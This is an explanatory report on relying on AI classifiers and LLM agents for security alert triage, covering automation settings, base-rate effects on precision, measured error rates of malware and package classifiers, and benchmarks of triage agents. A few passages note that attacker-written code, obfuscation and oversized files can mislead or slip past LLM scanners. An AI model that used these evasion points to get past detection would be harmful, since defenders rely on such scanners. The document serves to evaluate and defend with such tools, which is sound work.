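# Relying on AI classifiers as the final verdict in security incident triage

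## What is an AI verdict in incident triage, and when is it final?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work begins with alerts, which are notices of possible attacks from detection tools. It also receives suspicious files and emails that employees report. Triage is the first decision on each item, either to close it or to pass it on for investigation. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents in security, treats triage as the sorting and ranking that comes before any deeper look.

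An AI verdict is a classifier's decision that an item is malicious or benign. The verdict is final when the organisation acts on it with no further human judgment, for instance when software closes an alert or quarantines a file and no analyst looks at the case. Whether a verdict is final depends on the workflow. Two security operations centres (SOCs) can get the same verdict from the same model on the same alert, but one may use it as a hint for an analyst while the other acts on it without review. Some of these decisions have been automated for decades, since antivirus programs delete files without asking anyone. Machine-learning classifiers, and more recently large language models (LLMs), now also assess items that used to need a person, such as an unfamiliar script or an odd login.

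### A file and an alert on their way through a SOC

Suppose an accountant downloads an installer that no antivirus company has seen before. Microsoft documents each step its security products take in this case. The antivirus program on the laptop first checks the file using small machine-learning models that run on the device, an analysis of how the file behaves, and general rules for common malware. It can block the file immediately, with no person involved. If it cannot reach a clear answer, it sends metadata about the file to a cloud service, which applies its own machine learning and automated analysis and can often return a verdict within milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*. Software decides alone here too, too quickly for a person to take part.

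After the block, an alert may create an incident, the case record that analysts work from, and the incident can start an automated investigation. Microsoft's *Run automated investigations and responses* lists the possible verdicts of such an investigation on each piece of evidence: malicious, suspicious, or no threats found. For malicious and suspicious items, the system picks a remedy, such as quarantining the file, stopping a process or isolating the laptop.

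Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes settings that determine whether a remedy waits for a person's approval. Full automation carries out remedies on malicious items at once, and analysts can see each completed action in a log and undo it. Intermediate settings require approval, either for every file or only for files in certain folders. A request that nobody answers expires after seven days and counts as rejected, so the file stays where it was. Microsoft recommends full automation, which has been the default for new customers since August 2020. It cites its own customer data, in which organisations on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower settings. That figure doesn't measure how many harmless files were also removed, and customers who choose full automation may differ from the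 rest in other ways.

Suppose an attacker tries a few common passwords against every account in a company, a technique called password spraying, and a detection rule raises an alert on the run of failed logins. The alert goes into the SIEM (security information and event management system), where a SOC stores and searches its logs and alerts. Simple software may already close it at this point. SOCs write tuning rules that automatically resolve alerts matching a given description, and vendors supply some ready-made. One built-in rule in Microsoft Defender resolves employees' reports of suspicious emails. Microsoft's AI agent skips alerts that a rule has resolved, so Microsoft tells customers to switch that rule off if they want the agent to triage those reports.

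An alert that gets past the rules reaches what SOCs call tier-1 triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes this as the stage that handles most of the volume, where someone closes each alert or escalates it to more senior analysts, and where a closed alert may receive no further review. Junior analysts did this work for a long time, but Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent can now do it for emails that users report as phishing or malware, and a preview version covers a list of cloud and identity alerts, including password spraying. The agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. It resolves alerts that it concludes are false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it concludes that the activity is malicious.

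In a resolve-benign workflow, the AI agent closes the cases it classifies as benign without an analyst seeing them. The agent leaves a written explanation and a tag on every case, so analysts can filter for its decisions and reread them, but the closure stands whether or not anyone does. For reported emails, analysts can also correct a verdict and use the correction to teach the agent, though they have to open the case first.

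### What goes in and what comes out

A model trained on file features takes measurements of a file as input. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) gives a typical list for the company's antivirus product of the time: the file's name and size, its number of sections, the packing software used to disguise it, its entropy (how random its bytes look, which rises with compression and encryption) and partial hashes (fingerprints of parts of the file). The model learns which combinations go with malware by training on many files already known to be malicious or benign. It then labels each new file malicious or benign, usually from a score and a cut-off that the designers choose. The model runs very fast but gives an analyst little to check.

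A language model that reads code is given the program's text and an instruction to judge whether the code is malicious. The text may be a script, a software package's source files, or code that another tool has reconstructed from a compiled program. The model normally returns a label with an explanation, and sometimes a confidence figure. That figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Reading the text lets the model notice that a supposed calculator collects saved browser passwords. It also exposes the model to everything the program's author wrote, including comments, and the author may be the attacker.

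An LLM agent, a language model that can use tools before it decides, starts with much less evidence than a file classifier, which receives the whole file. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, the agent receives a single alert and a search interface to a live SIEM holding four days of recorded company activity. It has to work out which surrounding events matter and look them up before it dismisses or escalates the alert, so its evidence depends on what it searches for.

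*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) splits the same job among several agents. One routes the alert to a suitable procedure, such as the one for unusual logins. Others query user records and logs, and the last one weighs the findings and writes a report. If any procedure gives cause for escalation, the alert counts as actionable. The system makes about three tool calls per alert and takes a median of two and a half minutes, compared with 28 seconds for a single model given only the alert.

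CORTEX gives each non-actionable alert one of four sub-labels, including "Undetermined" for cases with insufficient evidence. A SOC that automatically closed every non-actionable alert would therefore close alerts with too little evidence to judge along with those the investigation had cleared. Returning no verdict is generally called abstention, whether the designers allowed for it or the model refused or failed, and every automated workflow has to send abstentions somewhere.

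### How much authority the verdict carries

The most limited use of a classifier is to rank the queue. Wei and colleagues mention AlertPro, a system that orders alerts so that analysts see the most pressing ones first. It doesn't close any alerts, so if the team works through the whole queue, a bad ranking only causes delays. But many teams never reach the bottom of the queue, and for them a low rank effectively closes an alert without anyone recording the closure.

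A classifier can also advise, attaching a verdict and its reasons to the alert and leaving the decision to an analyst. This nominally keeps a person in charge, but how much the person adds depends on whether they check the verdict. People are prone to automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output without enough independent checking. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), an annual survey with 444 responses from SOC staff, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. That leaves 43% using tools without a settled policy on their verdicts, so in those teams whether a verdict is final depends on the habits of the analyst on shift.

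Software with more authority can act on its own verdicts. It may close items it judges benign, as Microsoft's triage agent does. AACT, a system cited by Wei and colleagues, does the same, learning from analysts' past actions which alerts to close and which to escalate. Software may also block and quarantine items it judges malicious. An organisation can allow either kind of action without the other, and should consider them separately because wrongly closing an item means missing an attack, while wrongly blocking one disrupts legitimate work.

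Those errors are also discovered differently. When software wrongly quarantines the accountant's installer, the accountant cannot work and calls the help desk, and an analyst finds the action in the log and reverses it. When software wrongly closes the password-spraying alert, no employee's work is interrupted, so nobody reports a problem. The alert is marked "resolved", and the mistake surfaces only if the intruder trips another alarm or does visible damage. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), an article that draws on a security vendor's data, describes the same effect for low-severity alerts: if nobody investigates them, the threats among them are never found and the detection system gets no correction.

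A SOC usually gets a skewed picture of how well its tools work, because complaints about blocks arrive daily while evidence of wrongly closed incidents arrives rarely and late. But an unexpected email can be quarantined without anyone asking for it, and some missed attacks are discovered within the hour.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a benign item that the classifier labels malicious. A false negative, or missed attack, is a malicious item that it labels benign. Recall is the share of malicious items that the classifier labels malicious, and the false-negative rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it labels malicious. Precision is the share of items labeled malicious that are in fact malicious.

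Precision depends on something outside the classifier, the base rate, which is the share of all items that are malicious. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N items, b × N are malicious and the classifier flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N items are benign, and it wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Precision is the malicious flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

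precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a SOC has 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are attacks, so the base rate b is 0.5%. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called malicious | 45 | about 100 | about 145 |
| Called benign and closed | 5 | about 9,850 | about 9,855 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

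Only about 31% of the flagged alerts are attacks, because 1% of a very large harmless group outnumbers 90% of a very small malicious one. An analyst who receives the flagged alerts will find that more than two in three lead nowhere. (Researchers often merge precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. Here it is 0.46.)

By comparison, 99.95% of the closures are correct, but the other five are missed attacks, a tenth of the total. The percentage is high mostly because attacks are rare. A program that closed every alert unread would be right 99.5% of the time. A spot check is also unlikely to find these five. Roughly one closure in 2,000 is a missed attack, so an analyst who rereads 100 random closures has about a 5% chance of finding one.

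The same classifier can look excellent or useless depending on the base rate of attacks in the alerts used to test it. Tsegai and colleagues use a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) belong to attacks. A classifier with the recall and false-positive rate in the example would have a precision of about 95% on that sample.

At the other extreme, The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports on about 73,000 alerts that AI tools and agents triggered inside companies, mostly through ordinary use such as developers running coding agents. Of these, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were real security risks without any break-in, and 0.02% were real attacks. If only the real attacks counted as malicious, the example classifier's precision would fall below 2%. If the SOC also counted the risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off, and the classifier handled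 those equally well, precision would be about 85%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate and the testers' definition of malicious. Recall does not shift with the base rate in this way, so it better indicates what a resolve-benign workflow will miss, provided the attacks in the test resemble the ones the SOC will face.

SOC staff also say "false positive" when an older detection tool raises an alert that turns out to be harmless, before any AI has judged it. Suppose the failed logins came from a forgotten backup script with an expired password. Many analysts would call that alert a false positive. If an AI then closes it, the AI has made no error, but Microsoft's agent will still label the alert "False Positive". In a log, these labels record what the agent judges to be the detection rules' mistakes.

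Some SOC software distinguishes alerts on expected activity from false positives. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, lists "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" as a reason for closing an incident, separate from a false positive due to faulty alert logic. Microsoft's *Manage incidents* likewise separates expected activity, such as a security test, from technically inaccurate alerts. Tsegai and colleagues call alerts on expected activity "benign triggers". In these cases, the rule matched what it was meant to match, and only local knowledge shows that the activity was legitimate.

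The loose usage also affects published numbers. Wei and colleagues cite industry reports that put false positives at 40 to 45% of alerts and an academic study that puts them near 99%. Part of the gap could come from whether the count includes benign triggers. Both figures also describe the share of all alerts that are harmless, so neither is a false-positive rate under the formula, which divides by benign items alone.

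### How many alerts nobody reads

Every recent figure for how many alerts go uninvestigated comes from companies that sell a remedy. The newest is in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), which reports on a survey of 250 security professionals for Prophet Security, a vendor of AI for security operations centers (SOCs). Respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and an investigation took them 75 minutes. Sixty percent said an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. Two in five had disabled or considered disabling a detection rule because they could not keep up with its alerts.

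Other vendors' figures are higher. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated and 46% prove to be false positives in the SOC sense, based on a mid-2025 survey of 300 respondents by the research firm Omdia for Microsoft. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a Ponemon Institute survey, commissioned by the AI vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to handle them and leaves 63% uninvestigated. In the vendor data in The Hacker News, about 60% go unreviewed.

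The much-repeated figure that nearly half of all alerts go completely uninvestigated does not appear in Crowley (2025), *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, the published report of the survey credited with it. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper that the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, attributes the figure to that survey. If the report did support it, the figure would be the closest thing to an independent estimate, because SANS is a security training institute.

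A range from 28% to 63% is too wide for sampling error alone, and "investigate" probably does not mean the same thing in every survey. In the Ponemon figures, seven people get through about 1,600 alerts a day, which is two minutes per alert on eight-hour shifts, whereas the Prophet respondents spend 75 minutes. Organisations also differ greatly in size. Academic papers describe tens of thousands of alerts a day, while only a little over a quarter of Prophet's respondents receive more than 500. By the SANS paper's arithmetic, 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without a break. Even the lowest estimate leaves more than a quarter of alerts unread, and since every sponsor has a reason to push the number up, 28% is the safest one to reason from.

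For those alerts, the alternative to an AI verdict is no review at all. In the example of 10,000 alerts containing 50 attacks, analysts who read a random 72% of the alerts and judged every one correctly would still miss about 14 attacks. If they read 37%, they would miss 31 or 32. The classifier missed five.

Real analysts do worse than perfect judgment but better than random selection, because they start with the alerts their tools mark as severe. The comparison also holds only for alerts that nobody would have opened. If the AI closes alerts an analyst would have read, its misses have to be compared with the analyst's. An unread alert also still looks unread, so somebody can come back to it, while a wrongly closed one has a note explaining why it was supposedly harmless.

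## How accurate are AI verdicts on files and software packages?

The error rates in the worked example were hypothetical. Researchers have measured real error rates most thoroughly on files and software packages, because they can test many models on the same labelled collection. Measured recall ranges from 26% to nearly 100%, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test files.

### How Project Ire examines a file

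Malware analysts consider full reverse engineering the most reliable way to judge a program. Without any hint of where a compiled file came from, they examine its machine code to work out what it does. This is slow and requires experts. Project Ire, a prototype agent that Microsoft announced in August 2025, does this work with a language model and the same tools analysts use.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how Ire analyses a file. Ordinary analysis tools first identify the file's type and structure and mark areas of interest. Ire then reconstructs the program's control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which. The language model works through the functions on this map and summarises each key one, using decompilers, which turn machine code back into something close to source code, and other analysis tools. Ire records every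 result in a log called the chain of evidence, so a reviewer can trace the verdict to particular functions. It can also call a validator, a tool that compares the report's claims with the log and draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. The report ends in a verdict of malicious or benign.

Ire's validator checks the reasoning behind a verdict, but no program can confirm that a file is malicious in the way that a test can show whether code works. Many features, including defences against reverse engineering, appear in both malicious and harmless software. In one of Microsoft's examples, Ire correctly classified a hacking tool that shuts down antivirus programs as malicious but mistook one of the tool's functions for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later fixed the error by changing the decompiler's rules.

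### Project Ire on known drivers and on hard cases

Microsoft tested Ire on Windows drivers, the low-level programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to bypass security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the files correctly and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones as malicious. Its precision was 0.98. Its recall was 0.83, which means it missed about one in six malicious drivers.

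A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify and that were waiting for expert reverse engineers. All were created after the training cutoff of Ire's language models. Precision was still 0.89 and the false-positive rate only 4%, but recall fell to 0.26.

Microsoft's post doesn't give the number of malicious files in this test, but the three rates roughly determine it. Solving the precision formula for the base rate, with p for precision, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, gives

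b = (p × f) / (p × f + r × (1 − p)) = 0.0356 / 0.0642 ≈ 55%

The counts below are calculated from that share using rounded figures. The rounding alone could put the share anywhere between 50% and 60%.

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Ire | about 570 | about 70 | about 640 |
| Not flagged | about 1,630 | about 1,730 | about 3,360 |
| Total | about 2,200 | about 1,800 | about 4,000 |

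About 55% of the files Ire examined were malicious. Among the files it did not flag, about 49% were malicious, so a SOC that closed those cases as benign would have been wrong almost half the time. Ire's malicious verdicts were much more reliable, since 89% of the files it flagged were malicious. If Microsoft had blocked every flagged file without review, it would have stopped about 570 malicious programs and about 70 harmless ones, and its experts' queue would have shrunk by a sixth.

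Ire's precision would be much lower in a population with few malicious files. If 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, a base rate of 1%, Ire would flag 26 of them and 396 harmless files at the same recall and false-positive rate, for a precision of about 6%. This estimate is also calculated from rounded figures, and it is probably too pessimistic. The test used only files that every other tool had failed on, while an ordinary mix would contain many harmless programs that are easier to clear.

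The fall in recall from 0.83 to 0.26 has several possible causes. The hard files were selected for difficulty and weren't drivers. They were also newer than the models' training data, whereas the drivers came from public collections that may have been in that data. The published figures don't separate these effects.

Microsoft also reports that Ire was the first of its reverse engineers, human or machine, to write a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one particular sample from an advanced persistent threat (a skilled, long-term attacker). Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, from June 2026, describes a later case involving a variant of a known Windows backdoor. When the team picked up the file, one of 72 vendors on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and a week later 7 of 70 did. Ire called it malicious in a single run with no outside information.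 One function had a name that suggested a network driver, but its code only set the program to start at login. Ire noted the suspicious name and did not claim that the program intercepted traffic. The team had searched for files whose behaviour matched the backdoor, so this success cannot establish an error rate.

Ire was apparently not yet a finished product in August 2026. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, stated that it "will ship as Binary Analyzer" inside the Defender organisation. The only accuracy figures on the page were the 0.98 and 0.83 from the driver test.

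### A near-perfect classifier that had learned to recognise compilers

Ire analyzes each file at length. Most files are first checked by a much faster model, and test scores for such models look far better. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained several of them on a collection of 184,103 Windows programs. The harmless programs came from open-source toolchains (the compilers and related tools that turn source code into programs). Canale excluded from training one family of 3,634 harmless files built with Microsoft's C++ toolchain, including parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell.

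One of the models, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. On software from toolchains in its training data, with a cut-off score of 0.5, it missed 0.08% of the malware and flagged 0.09% of the harmless files. On the held-out family, it flagged 29.9% of the harmless files at the same cut-off. MalConv scored 18% of these harmless files above 0.999, and any cut-off high enough to avoid flagging 99% of them missed all the malware.

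A model that combined many small decision trees and used structural features, such as the contents of the file's header, still caught 99.2% of the malware in the held-out family.

Compilers leave characteristic patterns in the programs they produce, and MalConv had learned these patterns as much as signs of malice. The two went together in the training collection, so the shortcut worked there. Even a plain count of how often each byte value occurs was enough to rank a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99% of the time. Canale also tested whether MalConv failed because it reads only the first two megabytes of a file. A version that read whole files flagged 31% of the held-out family.

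Canale calculates that if one new program in 1,000 were malicious, the model would flag about 0.2% of new programs from familiar toolchains and about 30% after a change of toolchain. A flag would then be right about half the time on familiar software and about one time in 300 after the change. In Canale's design, a flag only sends the file to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a program to observe it, so a wrong flag wastes only computing time. An organisation that treated the flag as final would quarantine about three in ten harmless programs after a toolchain change.

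Canale then used scores from real files to simulate a company that installs 300 new harmless programs each working day. The classifier alone raised 1.6 false alarms a day on familiar toolchains and 57 on the unfamiliar one. At 3,000 new programs a day, the figures were 5.3 and 539. The classifier still caught at least 95% of the malicious programs throughout, so a team that tracked only missed attacks would not have noticed the rise in false alarms.

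Structural features don't always solve the problem, because models can learn shortcuts from them too. On macOS, 65% of the malware in the training period consisted of universal binaries, which hold versions for two kinds of processor, while none of the harmless programs did. A model that read only file headers learned this difference and ranked files almost perfectly in validation. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware had that format, and the model's ranking fell close to chance. Commercial products train on far broader collections, so the 30% figure may not apply to them, but a vendor's collection will also lack some compiler or file format that a customer uses.

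A classifier's accuracy falls less sharply with age. Canale trained a model on three months of Windows files from an older public dataset and tested it on each of the following eleven months. The model continued to rank malicious files above benign ones almost perfectly, but the cut-off set for a 0.1% false-positive rate produced 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Files from malware families absent from training grew from 1.3% to as much as 18% of a month's malware. The model caught 70 to 96% of these files, compared with 97 to 99% of those from known families. Monthly retraining mostly corrected these problems. Canale recommends running a structural model alongside the raw-byte one and monitoring how many alerts the cut-off produces.

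### Language models as reviewers of packages

Packages are bundles of code that programmers download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Attackers publish malicious packages or take over legitimate ones. The source code is usually available as text, so a language model can judge it without a decompiler.

In *MALTOTAL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches code for calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or open network connections. It extracts the code around each call and passes only that to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for a verdict. They tested it on code in five programming languages.

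| Language | Malicious items | Benign items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 | 3,256 | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 3,438 | 6,107 | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Go | 80 | 80 | 95.9% | 87.5% |
| Java | 75 | 75 | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 143 | 143 | 98.5% | 90.2% |

GuardDog, an open-source scanner that uses fixed rules, reached 92.4% precision and 92.9% recall on the same Python packages, so the language model's advantage there was modest. Its advantage was larger on JavaScript packages because GuardDog's precision on them was only 75.9%.

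The team then ran the system on about 120,000 GitHub repositories, and two experienced researchers reviewed every flag. Of the 1,553 flagged repositories, 502 were false positives. Another 487 were openly described as being for penetration testing, security research or malware collection. The remaining 564 were malicious and previously unknown. Precision was 68% if those 487 count as malicious and 36% if they don't, compared with 93% or more on the test set. The repositories were already suspicious, because the team took them from a list of projects with abnormal popularity signals. Nobody reviewed the repositories that the system did not flag, so the number of missed attacks is unknown.

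*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on single files, using five prompt styles and up to three settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The models seldom missed malware but often raised false alarms. Recall fell below 0.5 in 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, and precision fell below 0.5 in 51% of them. The best model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, had an average F1 score of 0.99 across its combinations, and the worst, a small open model, averaged 0.40.

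Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which usually helps language models, cut the average F1 score from 0.74 to 0.23. Many models then scored about as low as a program that calls every file malicious, which would get about 0.18. One model, Qwen-3 Coder, went from an F1 of 0 to a perfect 1 when only the temperature changed. The test used 103 files, of which ten were malicious. A model that misses one malicious file in four would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The differences between settings are too large to be just chance, but the test can't distinguish a good model from a very good one.

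*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite balance of errors on npm. It tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 4,884 JavaScript files, half of them malicious, from packages published between January 2025 and July 2026. Each model judged the files both with a single question and with a three-stage procedure in which it criticised its own first report. False positives were at most 0.5% in every combination, but the models missed 7% to 12% of the malicious files. Socket, which sells a package scanner, funded the work, and its staff labelled the packages.

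The gap between the two studies probably has more than one cause. The npm study used mostly newer models, its prompt asked for a score between 0 and 1 with 0.5 as the cut-off, and the packages were different.

### Recurring mistakes

Ryan and colleagues also asked the models which harmful behaviours each malicious package contained, and checked the answers against line-by-line labels. The models repeatedly reported behaviours that were not there. They tended to report an attack wherever code downloaded something, wrote a file or ran during installation, though harmless packages do all of these. For example, they often labelled a script that fetches a safe program "Payload Dropper". Only 0.3% of the answers matched the labels exactly, though 92% contained at least one correct behaviour. An analyst who acts on the model's explanation will therefore often look for behaviour that isn't in the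 package, even when the verdict is right.

The false positives that Zhao and colleagues found on GitHub have the same cause. Most were remote administration tools, system monitors and similar utilities that run system commands as part of their normal function. As with benign triggers, the evidence of whether an administrator or an intruder installed such a tool is outside the file.

Some malicious packages look harmless for the same reason. Attackers often publish a package under a name close to that of a popular one. A model given only the code can't use download counts to identify the original, and in Ryan and colleagues' test the models missed 75% of names that imitated a popular one by misspelling it. Zhao and colleagues' system likewise missed packages whose own code was clean but which had a malicious dependency.

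Obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that people can't easily read it, leads models both to flag harmless code and to miss malicious code. Developers use it to protect commercial code, and attackers use it to hide what their code does. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless package with over 5,000 downloads a week that a model flagged only because it contained an encoded block of code. They also cite earlier work in which models consistently flagged an obfuscated program that only printed a greeting. DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, judged one obfuscated file "likely a legitimate commercial library". After the researchers' software decoded the file, the model found that it sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address.

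Scanners also miss malicious files because of their size. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a scanner has to split, truncate or skip anything longer. Of the npm files, 512 were longer than 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and most setups could read only about 70% of these. The researchers counted each unread file as benign, because people could not check so many by hand at npm's scale. The miss rate on these large files was between 28% and 40%. For GPT-5 nano with a single question, large files made up about 7% of the malicious files but about a third of the misses, calculated from the published rates.

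Making large files readable reduced misses but did not eliminate them. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues wrote a preprocessor that decodes, trims and splits large files, which let the models read at least 98.8% of them. The miss rate on large files fell to between 16% and 22%, still about twice the rate for the whole collection. On the full set, where most files are small, the preprocessor raised the miss rate in some setups, in one case from 9.5% to 13%. Zhao and colleagues saw a related effect of length, with recall falling from 96.9% to 91.2% when they gave the model whole Python files instead of the relevant excerpts.

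### Why test scores flatter the models

About half the files in many of these tests are malicious. On the npm collection, GPT-5 nano's miss rate of 7.2% and false-positive rate of 0.5% give a precision above 99%. If only 1% of the files were malicious, the same rates would give a precision of about 65%. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI holds about 73 benign packages for each malicious one, but they tested at about ten to one to save computing costs. With most prompts, GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms on 93 benign files, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. At 73 to one, a 3% rate would leave precision at about 31% even if the model caught every malicious package.

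Such conversions assume that the false-positive rate stays the same when the mix of files changes, but Zhao and colleagues' GitHub run suggests that it may fall. On their Python and JavaScript test sets, the published figures imply that the system flagged about 4% of benign items. On GitHub it flagged about 0.4%, perhaps because many ordinary repositories contain little that resembles an attack. Even so, about a third of its GitHub flags were wrong.

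Easy benign examples also raise scores. Zhao and colleagues took the benign half of their Go, Java and PHP samples from GitHub projects with many stars, which tend to be well maintained and are probably well represented in a model's training data. Ryan and colleagues used the shortest benign packages available, none longer than 260 lines, to match the small size of the malicious ones. Neither set contains much of the obscure or badly written software that makes up a large part of what a SOC judges.

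In 2019 the TESSERACT project showed how much mixing old and new files in tests inflates malware classifiers' scores, and Canale follows its rule of training on earlier months and testing on later ones. The rule is harder to apply to language models because their training data may include the test files, or articles that name them as malware. Zhao and colleagues compared packages from before May 2024 with 260 malicious ones from after January 2025, by which time both models they checked had been trained. On Python, DeepSeek-V3's recall fell from 96.9% to 92.6% and GPT-4o's from 97.0% to 91.0%. On JavaScript, DeepSeek-V3's recall rose by nearly four points. With 130 newer packages per language, four points is about five packages, so memorisation seems to have helped a little at most. The comparison also can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of changes in the attacks.

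The labels themselves can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues began with 870 repositories that an earlier project had listed as malicious and kept 298. Some of the rest had disappeared or contained Android malware, which their system doesn't handle, but others held no malicious code. In Ryan and colleagues' data, the labels for one package recorded a remote-control backdoor that was commented out and so never ran. A model ignored it and reported a command that did run, and its answer was scored as wrong. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that Project Ire had several times contradicted a human expert and proved right.

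Corrections of that kind would raise the models' scores, but a different flaw in the labels hides their misses. The npm researchers took their malicious files from packages that human reviewers or a public vulnerability database had already confirmed as malicious, which is the only practical way to get reliable labels. A malicious package that nobody detected is either missing from such a collection or included among the benign files, where a model that also misses it is scored as correct. Recall measured this way covers only attacks that somebody has already caught, and it may be lower on the others.

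## How often do AI agents dismiss real attacks when they triage alerts?

In published tests, AI agents wrongly closed between zero and 70% of attack alerts. Test design accounts for that range at least as much as model quality does. One would expect agents to miss more attacks than file classifiers do, because agents start with less evidence.

### One model, five ways of working

The highest miss rates come from ALERT-BENCH, a test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built around a searchable SIEM. Of its 1,247 alerts, 225 are from attacks, all in a single campaign. The agent closes or escalates each alert, and the team compares its decisions with hidden labels.

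Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, which was a year and a half old when the results appeared in October 2026. The team organised the model's work in five ways.

| Approach | How the agent works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Reads the alert, searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 (52%) |
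| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 5 each | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 7 | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions that check its decision | 10 | 158 (70%) |

The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from the published totals. The simplest approach did best and used the fewest tokens, about 5,100 per alert compared with 33,400 for Chain-of-Verification.

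Direct-Prompt's published scores imply a precision of about 99%, so almost none of its escalations would have been false alarms. However, of the roughly 1,110 alerts it closed, 91 (8%) were attacks. Self-Consistency sent analysts only 8.5% of all alerts, the smallest share of the five, although 18% of the alerts belonged to the attack.

### What went wrong in the investigations

The clearest pattern in the 6,235 recorded investigations was that agents closed attack alerts more often when their searches returned nothing. ReAct closed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search found records and 99% when none did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 28% and 80%. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, but it can also mean that the agent searched the wrong hours or the wrong machine, and none of the five approaches included a check for this.

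According to the published counts, agents across the five approaches closed 1,148 alerts after investigations that found no records, and 211 of those alerts (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so closing an alert after an empty search was no safer than closing one picked at random. When a search had found something, about 9% of closures were wrong.

Searching for longer made the agents more likely to dismiss real attacks. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but 11.9% after two empty searches. On the 120 attack alerts where both agents found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall mainly because it ended up with no records more often. But the agents had found records in about two thirds of the investigations that missed an attack, so empty searches explain only part of the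 problem.

Self-review also made triage less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 of its decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Most of these changes escalated harmless alerts, and its false positives rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 decisions, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong. Its new errors were mostly dismissed attacks, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new evidence and had only reread what was already in the conversation.

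The agents also gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one. The opposite would be better, because a closed alert normally gets no further review. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Only Direct-Prompt showed no difference. Some of the gap may come from the alerts, because a website scan leaves many more related records to find than a routine login does.

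At least one of the five approaches caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so the evidence was usually there to find. All five missed the other 26. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

### Two detection rules beat all five agents

A weakness of the benchmark is that the detection rule alone identifies nearly all of its attack alerts. According to the benchmark's breakdown by rule, 187 of the 225 attack alerts come from a rule that reports web server errors in response to faulty requests, and 33 come from a rule that reports repeated such errors from one source. No harmless alert in the sample comes from either rule. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would therefore catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Its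 F1 score would be 0.99, while the best of the five agents scored 0.74. AIDA, the team's design that requires stronger evidence before it closes an alert, scored 0.96.

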